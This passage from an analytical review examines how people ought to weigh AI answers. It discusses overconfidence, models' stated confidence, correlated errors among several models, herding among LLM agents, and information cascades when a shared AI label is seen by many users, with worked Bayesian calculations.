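Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The rational standard that Biswas and colleagues use, a full reset between tasks, seems too strict. If an AI that is good at grammar also tends to be good at planning trips, experience with one task is evidence about the other. Whether 3 to 4 points is too much depends on how strongly accuracy on different tasks is correlated in real systems.

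People also expect more of some chatbots than of their peers. In Fu and Hanaki's *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More than Their Peers to Detect Deepfake News?* (2024), students in Osaka estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another participant. They gave more weight to GPT-4, whose estimates were better. They also relied more on linguists than on peers, but whether they relied more on linguists or on GPT-4 changed between two waves of the experiment. Participants estimated percentages, so the experiment doesn't test how people weigh a "yes" or "no". But it supports the prediction that people give more weight to a source they think is better, which the quizzes could not test.

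Fu and Hanaki also look separately at whether participants used the advice and how much they adjusted their estimates. Participants were more likely to use advice that was further from their first estimate, but those who used it moved a smaller share of the distance toward it. Their greater use of distant advice resembles the result of the age-guessing experiment, where people mostly didn't change their reports unless the AI contradicted them.

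### Why people can underweight an answer and still accept it

People can accept a chatbot's answers often and still underweight them, partly because a person who is close to switching will change their answer on weak evidence. People are more likely to be close to switching when they type an answer than when they choose yes or no. A person is at least 50% sure of whichever yes/no answer they favour, but when there are many possible answers, they may favour one while being only 30% sure of it.

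Suppose a person gives probability p to their own answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other possible answers. A model that is right with probability a, and whose mistakes are equally spread out, gives a different answer. The odds that the model's answer is right, compared with the person's, are then

a(1 − p) / (p(1 − a))

These odds exceed 1 whenever a is greater than p, so, as with yes/no questions, the person should switch if their confidence is below the model's accuracy. In the film study, unaided confidence averaged 30%, so a typical participant should have accepted the chatbot's answer if they thought the chatbot was right more than 30% of the time.

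Underweighting the chatbot's answer would not necessarily have stopped them from switching. Someone who is 30% sure of one colour out of ten, and thinks the chatbot is right 70% of the time, would switch to the chatbot's colour if they gave their own prior full weight and the chatbot's answer an exponent above about 0.44. The exponent estimated from the age-guessing data, 0.51, is above that threshold, but the 0.26 estimated for radiologists is below it. Someone with no favourite colour would switch at any exponent above zero.

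The choice of questions also matters. The film study tested a chatbot that was nearly always wrong, so it is weak evidence of the average effect of having one. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest film question but often got the others right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. The chatbot was right half the time, and average accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. If people behaved the same way at other levels of chatbot accuracy, they would benefit from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. For the group that received pay and feedback, who did better on their own, the break-even point would be about 53%.

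High acceptance can also be justified. A person who correctly believes that a chatbot is usually right will follow it when it errs, unless something about the question reveals the error. Participants in the film study got no feedback, and nobody told them that the researchers had picked the questions to make the chatbot fail. Some might have known that chatbots are weak on obscure visual details, but a wrong answer about the colour of a turtle looks much like a right one. By the standard that judges people on the evidence they had, most of these cases are hard to call overreliance. The term fits better for people who could have watched a one-minute video or solved the puzzle themselves.

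These replies work only if the people who gave up right answers were unsure of them. That is plausible for the film study, where unaided confidence was low. But neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave asked participants what they believed before showing them the chatbot's answer, so nobody can check whether they were unsure. Sun and colleagues did ask, and found that the people whose answers improved had mostly been unsure.

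### The rise in confidence

If an AI's answers make a well-calibrated person more accurate, their average confidence should rise by the same amount. The table compares accuracy and confidence in the experiments that report both on a 100-point scale. For Sun and colleagues, "without AI" means before people saw the model's answer. For Shaw and Nave, accuracy with AI is the average over right and wrong advice.

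| Experiment | Correct without AI | Confidence without AI | Correct with AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, experiment 2, unpaid | 28% | 30% | 10% | 76% |
| Shaw and Nave, experiment 1 | 46% | 65% | 51% | 77% |
| Sun and colleagues, answer only | 63% | 67% | 69% | 78% |
| Sun and colleagues, answer and stated confidence | 62% | 69% | 70% | 85% |

The film study has the largest gap but may be the easiest to explain. People working alone were almost perfectly calibrated. With the chatbot, their confidence would have been about right if the chatbot had answered three quarters of the questions correctly, which is a plausible expectation of chatbots in general. The fall in refusals explains little of the rise in confidence. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, the people who answered without AI would have averaged only 36%.

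In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 12 points more confident but only about 5 points more accurate. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. The third experiment asked about confidence after each puzzle, and people were about as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right. This may be because the wrong advice was always the tempting answer, so it often agreed with their first thought.

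Confidence did not rise in every experiment. In the video study, it averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with or without AI, and stayed there when the assistant gave false answers. It had little room to rise, but people who had seen only a false answer were almost as sure as people who had watched the video.

The results from Sun and colleagues are the hardest to dismiss, because they used ordinary models that helped people on average. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two views of how people should use an AI's answer. Suppose someone is 67% sure of their own answer and then sees the answer of a model that is right 70% of the time. On one view, the answer of a reliable enough AI should replace the person's own reasons, so they should be 70% sure of the model's answer whether or not it matches theirs. On the other view, which Lange defends, the person should weigh the model's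 answer together with their other evidence. If the person's errors and the model's are independent, they should be 82% sure of the model's answer when it matches theirs and 54% sure when it doesn't, which again averages 70%. Neither view supports the 78% that people reported.

Double counting may explain part of the increase in overconfidence. People tended to be right on the same questions as the models (the correlation was 0.18), so a model's agreement was weaker evidence than an independent source's would have been. By a rough calculation, ignoring this overlap would make a person about 2 points too confident on average. Sun and colleagues estimate that seeing the answer alone increased overconfidence by about 4 points.

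The rise also conflicts with the age-guessing experiment, in which people's reported beliefs barely changed when the AI agreed with them. Disagreement should make people less sure of whichever answer they end up with, so most of the rise in Sun and colleagues' data presumably came from questions where the model agreed. Participants in the age-guessing experiment saw an unnamed "AI Assistant" judge faces, whereas Sun and colleagues named well-known models and asked about facts. Either difference could contribute to the conflict, but no experiment here varies them one at a time.

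### Wording, length and stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how a model's wording affects people's confidence in it. In the main experiments, 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be right. The questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, and too hard for most participants. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so following the model was sensible.

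The researchers could also read the probability each model internally assigned to its answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, this probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about accuracy contained in the internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

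In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models express low, medium or high certainty about the same answers. The shortest versions differed in little except the stated certainty, from "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longer versions also differed in content, because the low-certainty responses often added reasons for doubt. Across all lengths, people gave clearly higher ratings at each step up in certainty. They treated the wording as evidence about accuracy, which is reasonable only if a model's wording is more certain when its answer is more likely to be right.

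Sun and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was much too high. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 stated average confidence of about 94% to 95% but were right 35%, 63% and 73% of the time, respectively. Stated confidence still carried some information, since each model was less accurate when it stated lower confidence. The models shown to participants were right only about half the time when they stated 90% confidence or less. Such an answer has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

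Showing people the models' stated confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with showing the answer alone, but it made them more overconfident. People discounted these figures somewhat, ending at 85% confidence when the three models' average was about 92%.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A 2026 position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, still describes stated confidence as only loosely tied to accuracy. It relies on earlier studies, however, so it is unclear how much current models have improved.

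Across the three models, people also rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be right than the same answers with short ones, and both as more likely than answers with no explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers controlled the length, so a long explanation was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. The length therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and a person who knew this would have ignored the length, however accurate they thought the model was.

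## Agreement between several models or repeated answers

People who doubt a model's answer can ask two more models, or ask the same one twice more. If all three answers are "yes", together they have three times the weight of one answer under the difference rule, but only the weight of one under the proportion rule. The difference rule is correct for independent and equally accurate models, but real models share many mistakes, so three matching answers can be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

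### Independent models

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out the independent case. Each of K advisers answers a yes/no question correctly with the same probability p, which is above 50%, and wrongly with probability q = 1 − p. If the majority leads by d votes, the probability that it is right is

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

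If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all agree on 52% of questions, and their shared answer will be right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they split two to one, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model. These figures follow from the difference rule for someone who starts from even odds.

Adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Sasahara and colleagues point out that it also makes disagreement more common. They call a panel split when at least two advisers are on each side, which has probability

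1 − q^(K−1) (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split, with at least two advisers on each side, about 61% of the time. A user who treated every split as a sign of failure would reject many correct answers.

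As a panel grows, a correct majority and a split (any vote short of near-unanimity) both become almost certain, and the advisers' accuracy determines which does so faster. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (4pq)^(K/2). These shrink at the same rate when p² = 4pq, so p = 4q, which is 80% accuracy. At 80% or above, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with 6 at 60%.

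The margin of the vote is more useful than the crossing for deciding when to distrust a panel. The crossing can't be used for that because a panel can be split and still be right. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that designers use the crossing to choose which panel sizes to test on users, but they haven't run such tests themselves.

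### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

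*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

These percentages don't carry over to yes/no questions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. What matters there is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, whose errors have correlation ρ:

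both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, they are both wrong on 4% of questions when their errors are independent, and on 8.8% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. That correlation lowers the likelihood ratio of their agreement from 16 to about 8.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Pairing models from different families didn't help much. When the researchers read judgments from the models' internal activations instead of their text, errors were less correlated in cross-family pairs (0.26) than in same-family pairs (0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in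 same-family pairs, and with a second way of reading the activations, cross-family pairs accepted slightly more. How often each model errs also matters, so a more independent but less accurate second model may be no improvement.

Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often every model is wrong on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the pairwise correlations. But that 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by every model.

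### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted for about as much as 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

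Kohli counts an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators chose it. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, though, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

How sure a user should be when all the models agree depends on how their errors coincide, which the number of effective votes doesn't determine. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time. On some share of questions they all give the same answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same source, and on the rest they answer independently. That share equals the correlation between their errors. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is right.

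| Correlation between errors | Three models agree | Nine models agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 87% |
| 0.39 | 88% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

With the correlation that Kohli measured, agreement from two more models raises a user's confidence from 80% to 88%. Agreement among nine models is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Nine independent models with 80% accuracy would all agree on only 13% of questions, so when nine do agree, it is most likely because they share a source. These numbers assume that the models' errors overlap completely or not at all, and partial overlap would change them. Kohli's unanimous panels did much better than a single judge, which was right about 68% of the time, though this may be partly because the models tended to agree on easier items.

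Unanimous agreement can add little evidence even when the majority is usually right, as an example from Sasahara and colleagues shows. Three advisers are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all three are wrong on 20%. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if the advisers were independent (78.4%). The majority is always right when one adviser dissents, but when all three agree, they are right only 71% of the time, barely more often than one adviser alone.

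### Asking one model several times

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again in a new conversation can produce a different answer. If the wording and settings stay the same, the answers are independent given the question, but they are not independent given the truth, because a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. Asking more times gives a better estimate of which answer the model tends to give, but that answer may still be wrong.

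Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 35% of the time on the rest. It is right 80% of the time overall when asked once. If a user asks each question many times and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it will be right about 75% of the time overall.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who each asked models hard science questions 50 times. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases and 48% of cases overall, so consistency was hardly any evidence of accuracy. Consistency was better evidence with a smaller version of the model that people had told to reason step by step. That version's most common answer was right 72% of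 the time when it was that consistent and 58% of the time overall.

### Models that saw one another's answers

Agreement is even weaker evidence when models have seen one another's answers. Suppose three models, each right 80% of the time on its own, answer in turn. The second and third each adopt the first model's answer half the time, whether or not it is right. If all three agree, the likelihood ratio is 9, compared with 64 if they had answered independently. A later model's disagreement with the first keeps its full weight, as does a chatbot's disagreement with its user when the chatbot sometimes repeats the user's view.

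Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured how strongly models follow earlier choices. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. In their version, each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. They tested 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each. Some agents saw no earlier recommendations, some saw a running count for each song, and some saw the counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

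Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. When agents saw only the counts, the average shift, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, was about nine times as large as in the human experiment. It was four times as large when the list was also in order of popularity. Models that reason before answering shifted less, and with the ordered list GPT-5 was close to the human level. Human choices moved back towards the songs' underlying appeal in the second half of 15 of 16 trials, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

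The comparison with humans is only rough, because people in the Music Lab listened to the songs and downloaded as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Each group of agents was made up of copies of one model, so a mix of models might behave differently. A song recommendation has no right answer, so the experiment shows how strongly models follow one another but not how often this leads them to wrong answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments on factual questions in which an apparent consensus among peers led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone.

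### How people use several AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what people do when several AIs advise them. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 yes/no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for people answering alone.

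People with three AIs were more accurate than people with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not clearly so on the reoffending task. Five AIs gave no clear improvement over one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that wide disagreement among the AIs confused people. The AIs had also all learned from the same 500 cases, so overlapping errors could have limited the benefit.

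On the reoffending task, participants switched their answers 67% of the time when all five AIs disagreed with them, but 38% of the time when one of the five agreed with them. The drop was similar on the dating task, but smaller and not statistically significant on the income task. When the AIs split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and their confidence fell on two of the three tasks.

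Tsuchiya and Baba describe people's strong tendency to follow a unanimous panel of AIs as overreliance. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. But unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, so following them was usually reasonable given the evidence people had.

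No study seems to have tested the difference rule directly on AI answers. Tsuchiya and Baba's results allow a rough check, because several of their panels had the same margin. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer.

| AI vote | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
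| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Under the difference rule, panels with the same margin should have the same effect, but people followed the majority less when more AIs were on each side. Under the proportion rule, one AI should be as persuasive as three or five that agree, but people switched much more often for the larger panels. Neither rule fits, although the comparison has weaknesses. Panels of different sizes advised different people, the AIs probably split on different questions from those they agreed on, and each figure comes from only about 30 people. However, the result for panels with the same margin held on all three tasks.

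People may have had good reason to depart from the difference rule, because a split suggests that the question is hard. Suppose the AIs are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the other half, and users can't tell which is which. A unanimous panel of three is then right 92% of the time, a four-to-one majority 78%, a single AI 75%, a two-to-one majority 61% and a three-to-two majority 56%. People's willingness to switch followed the same order on the income and reoffending tasks. It also did on the dating task, except that people switched about as often for a single AI as for a four-to-one majority.

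A second opinion can also make people too sceptical. According to Sasahara and colleagues' summary of *Does more advice help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), a second opinion improves people's reliance on an AI only if it doesn't disagree too often on questions the AI got right.

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment doesn't show whether people allow for errors that the AIs share. Research on other kinds of evidence suggests that many would not. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that people often treat correlated reports as independent. Sasahara and colleagues cite newer experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in which both individuals and small groups often made this mistake. If three models agree, each is 80% accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in the table above, their answer has an 88% chance of being right. A user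 who treats the three answers as independent will be 98.5% sure of it.

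## Chains of judgment and the spread of a wrong answer

A model's wrong answer can spread in two ways. Many people may privately ask the same model, or later people may also see the judgments of earlier people who saw its answer. Both make people's mistakes coincide, but the second also creates a public record that looks like independent support for the answer.

Even when people consult an AI only in private, it can make each of them more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. If 101 people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes 10 percentage points more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. Real people's errors overlap, so their majority would start out less accurate and its accuracy would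 fall less.

### How a cascade starts without AI

In separate 1992 papers, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how people who reason correctly can stop learning from one another. In the standard version, people answer a question in turn. Each has a private impression and sees all the earlier answers, but not the impressions behind them. The table shows five people whose impressions are each right 70% of the time, so each impression has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. They start from even odds, and the correct answer is "no".

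| Person | Own impression | Earlier answers | Belief in "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | none | 70% | yes |
| 2 | yes | 1 yes | 84% | yes |
| 3 | no | 2 yes | 70% | yes |
| 4 | no | 3 yes | 70% | yes |
| 5 | no | 4 yes | 70% | yes |

The third person's impression is "no", but the record implies two impressions of "yes", so "yes" is still the better bet. Since the third person would have answered "yes" with either impression, the fourth person learns nothing from that answer. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after. All five people give the wrong answer, even though three of them had the right impression.

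These people follow the difference rule, but they count only the answers that reveal an impression. A cascade starts once one answer leads by two. If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel and the third person starts afresh. If people go with their own impression when it exactly cancels the record, about 16% of chains end in a wrong cascade, however many people join. Pooling all the impressions in a long chain would give the right answer almost every time.

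In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in the kind of urn game that Weizsäcker pooled, where players take turns guessing which urn their balls came from. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in the 2004 draft of *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of Anderson and Holt's 45 six-person chains, and formed but broke in 27%.

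Six people are too few to show whether cascades last, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 chains of 20 or 40 students. Only 25 of these had a cascade that survived to the end. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so later people could learn something from a break. The next cascade was right about 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, but wrong less than 6% of the time after a right one broke. Chains therefore moved towards the right answer, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer.

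In the version published in 2007, Goeree and colleagues report strong evidence that people overweight their private information, as Weizsäcker also found. Overweighting costs the person money but helps those who come later, because people's choices keep revealing their private information.

People defy cascades less often when the evidence is stronger. When a ball pointed to the right urn five times in nine, a cascade lasted to the end in 5 of 172 chains. At six times in nine, one lasted in 20 of 150 chains. At three times in four, tested in a single extra session of 20-person chains, one lasted in 28 of 30. People seem to defy a cascade mainly when they have little to lose by doing so.

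### One AI answer that everyone sees

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI answer to the classical model. In its setting, a social media platform uses AI to label a news story as real or fake, and users post their own verdicts below it. Each user sees the label and the earlier verdicts and has a private impression of the story. Because everyone sees the same label, a calibrated user counts it once, no matter how many earlier users have echoed it.

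Suppose again that users' impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 80% of the time, and that the label is "real". For a first user who thinks the story is fake, the odds that it is real are 4 ÷ 2.33, or 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. The first user would therefore post "real" whether they thought the story was real or fake. The second user learns nothing from that post and faces the same calculation, as does every later user. The posts never reveal anyone's private impression, so the group is right exactly when the label is right.

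Nobody in this chain overweights the AI or, under the definition used here, overrelies on it. Each user gives the label the correct likelihood ratio and is more likely to be right than if they trusted their own impression. A wrong label still goes uncorrected because the verdicts don't reveal the evidence that could have corrected it.

The same thing happens whenever users think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impression, a threshold that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. An AI can pass it easily because it is compared with one person, not the group. The threshold also depends on what people already believe. If users start out 62% sure of the AI's answer, an AI that is right 59% of the time is enough to start a cascade at once, but it has to be right 79% of the time if they start out 62% sure of the opposite.

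Below the threshold, private impressions do enter the record. With a label that is right 60% of the time, "real" gives odds of only 1.5. A first user who thinks the story is fake lowers the odds to 0.64 and posts "fake", which reveals the impression. What follows depends on the first two posts:

- If the first user posts "real", the label and the post together outweigh any single impression, and everyone afterwards posts "real".
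- If the first two users both post "fake", everyone afterwards posts "fake".
- If the first posts "fake" and the second "real", the two cancel and the third user starts from the label alone.

When the label is wrong, each informative impression contradicts it 70% of the time. The chance c that the group ends up correcting it therefore satisfies

c = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3c)

which gives 62%. When the label is right, the chance k that the group keeps its answer satisfies

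k = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7k

which gives 89%. These figures are the same for any label that users think is less than 70% accurate (but better than chance). Its true accuracy only determines how often the chain starts from a right answer.

The table shows how often the group settles on the truth, depending on whether users treat the AI as stronger or weaker evidence than their own impressions.

| AI is right | Treated as stronger | Treated as weaker |
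|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 55% | 77% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 81% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 83% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 86% |

Trusting a weak AI too much does far more harm than trusting a strong one too little. The two columns cross at an accuracy of about 84%. Between 70% and 84%, a group does better if its members give the AI less weight than it deserves, although the first few users make more mistakes as a result. If failing to correct a wrong label is twice as bad as losing a right one, the crossing point rises to 92%.

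Whether a weak label is better than none depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. Without AI, a second person whose impression contradicts the first person's answer faces even odds. The group would be right 70% of the time if everyone in that position copied the first answer, and 84% of the time if everyone followed their own impression. In the urn experiments of Goeree and colleagues, 85% followed the ball they had drawn themselves, and at that rate the group would be right 81% of the time. A label that is right 60% of the time decides all these ties, and the group is then right 78% of the time. A group can therefore do slightly worse with a weak AI than without one, even if everybody weighs its answer correctly.

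The model also assumes that everyone's impression is equally good, but in the quizzes some students knew the answer and most guessed. Someone who is right 90% of the time would contradict an 80% label when their impression differed, so their post would reveal their impression to anyone who knew how reliable they were. Later users who took them for an ordinary user would give the post too little weight, though they should wonder whether the author was ordinary, since no ordinary user would have contradicted the label.

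### Counting followers as witnesses

Suppose an observer finds 50 verdicts of "real" and none of "fake" below the 80% label. All 50 users followed the label, so the observer should still be only 80% sure that the story is real. An observer who treats the users as independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, multiplies the odds by 2.33 fifty times and arrives at about 2.5 billion billion to one that it is real.

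Giving each verdict less weight doesn't solve the problem. At 1.15 per peer, the lowest weight from the quiz experiments, someone using the difference rule would still reach odds of about 1,080 to 1 after 50 matching verdicts. Each follower multiplies the odds by 1.15 without adding any evidence. Someone using the proportion rule would make a smaller mistake, because 50 unanimous verdicts would count for no more than five would.

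With the 60% label, 50 matching verdicts of "real" reflect only the label and the first user's private impression, so the observer should be 78% sure. Lu and colleagues show that this limit is general. In their model, the evidence in the record stops growing once a cascade has formed, but someone who counts every verdict keeps growing more confident in proportion to the number of users.

Perfect agreement among many people is a clue that their answers share a source, as it is with a panel of models. Fifty independent people who are each right 70% of the time would usually split about 35 to 15.

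### What people did in 480 chains

To see how real users weigh such a label, Lu and colleagues reused data from an experiment reported in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022). The participants were 538 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 10 of 40 news stories about COVID-19 and knew that half of the stories in the set were real. For each story, they gave a first verdict, saw the final verdicts of everyone before them in the chain, and then gave their own final verdict. Most chains had 11 people. In 160 of the 480 chains there was no AI. In another 160, people saw the AI's answer before giving their first verdict, and in the remaining 160 they saw it afterwards, alongside the other people's verdicts.

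The researchers tuned the AI, a simple text classifier, to be right on 75% of the stories so that it would make enough mistakes to study. Participants never learned whether its answers were right. Their own unaided accuracy, estimated from a pilot study, was about 51.5%, barely better than chance. Calibrated Bayesians who knew these figures would all have copied the AI.

The first participant in a chain agreed with the AI about 65% of the time, and agreement stayed between 56% and 71% at every later position. All the verdicts matched the AI's answer in only 4% of the chains that showed it first and 12% of those that showed it second. But the AI's answer still influenced the majority verdict. Without AI, the majority was right in roughly 54% of chains. When the AI was right, this rose to 71%. When the AI was wrong, it fell to 33% in chains that showed the AI's answer first and 38% in those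 that showed it second.

With the AI, the majority was right about 61% or 62% of the time, averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers. In this experiment, a complete cascade, with everyone copying the AI, would have raised that to 75%.

Lu and colleagues estimated the weights from people's choices. The table compares them with the weights for a calibrated Bayesian who treats each peer's verdict as an independent impression.

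| Weight of one AI answer, compared with | AI shown second | AI shown first | Calibrated Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own impression | 0.49 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67) | not measurable | 18 |
| One peer's verdict | 3.5 | 6.1 | 18 |

The average person therefore gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression and stayed below the threshold. This comparison isn't possible for people who saw the AI's answer first, because they had no impression formed without it. The average person also gave their own impression about as much weight as seven peers' verdicts, although it was no more accurate than one peer's. Some of that weight may come from reluctance to change an answer they had just given, which the method can't separate from trust in their own judgment.

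The Bayesian figure of 18 is very sensitive to the estimate of people's unaided accuracy, because it is the log-odds for 75% divided by the log-odds for 51.5%, and the second number is close to zero. If people's unaided accuracy had been 55%, the figure would be 5.5, which lies between the two measured weights on the AI relative to a peer. The finding that people gave the AI too little weight compared with their own impressions is much less sensitive to this estimate, because 0.49 is far below both 18 and 5.5.

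The analysis also assumes the difference rule, so it measures the weight of each step without testing that rule against the proportion rule.

The gap between 3.5 and 6.1 suggests that an AI answer has more influence if people see it before forming their own view. People who saw it first did give first verdicts that matched it more often. But the fitted coefficients for the AI were similar in the two groups (0.47 and 0.42), while the coefficient for peers was lower when the AI came first (1.41 against 2.18). Only the ratios are strictly comparable, but people who saw the AI's answer first may have discounted their peers more rather than trusted the AI more. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found no clear effect of timing on final accuracy.

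Some people may cross the threshold even when the average person does not. When Lu and colleagues sorted participants into types, about 20% fell into a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. About 46% gave it much less, and the method, which had only about ten verdicts from each person, couldn't clearly place the remaining 34%. A person in the first group adds no private evidence to the record, but the next person may well do so, which helps explain why whole chains rarely ended up just following the AI.

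### Does seeing others amplify the AI's effect?

In a second experiment with 1,098 people, the 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues more directly compared the two ways an error can spread. Some participants saw earlier verdicts and others judged without them. When a wrong AI answer came first, it lowered individual accuracy by 0.27 standard deviations among people judging alone and by 0.30 among those who saw earlier verdicts. When it came second, the drops were 0.42 and 0.33. The researchers report these differences as statistically significant, but they tested them on 1,000 resamples of the same data, which can make almost any difference look reliable. The confidence intervals for the effects overlap heavily.

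In the first experiment, the AI's effect on the majority's accuracy did not change as more people joined the chain. The effect should have grown if people had increasingly copied earlier answers that the AI had influenced. Both results suggest that the AI influenced people mostly through the answer they saw themselves, and little through their peers.

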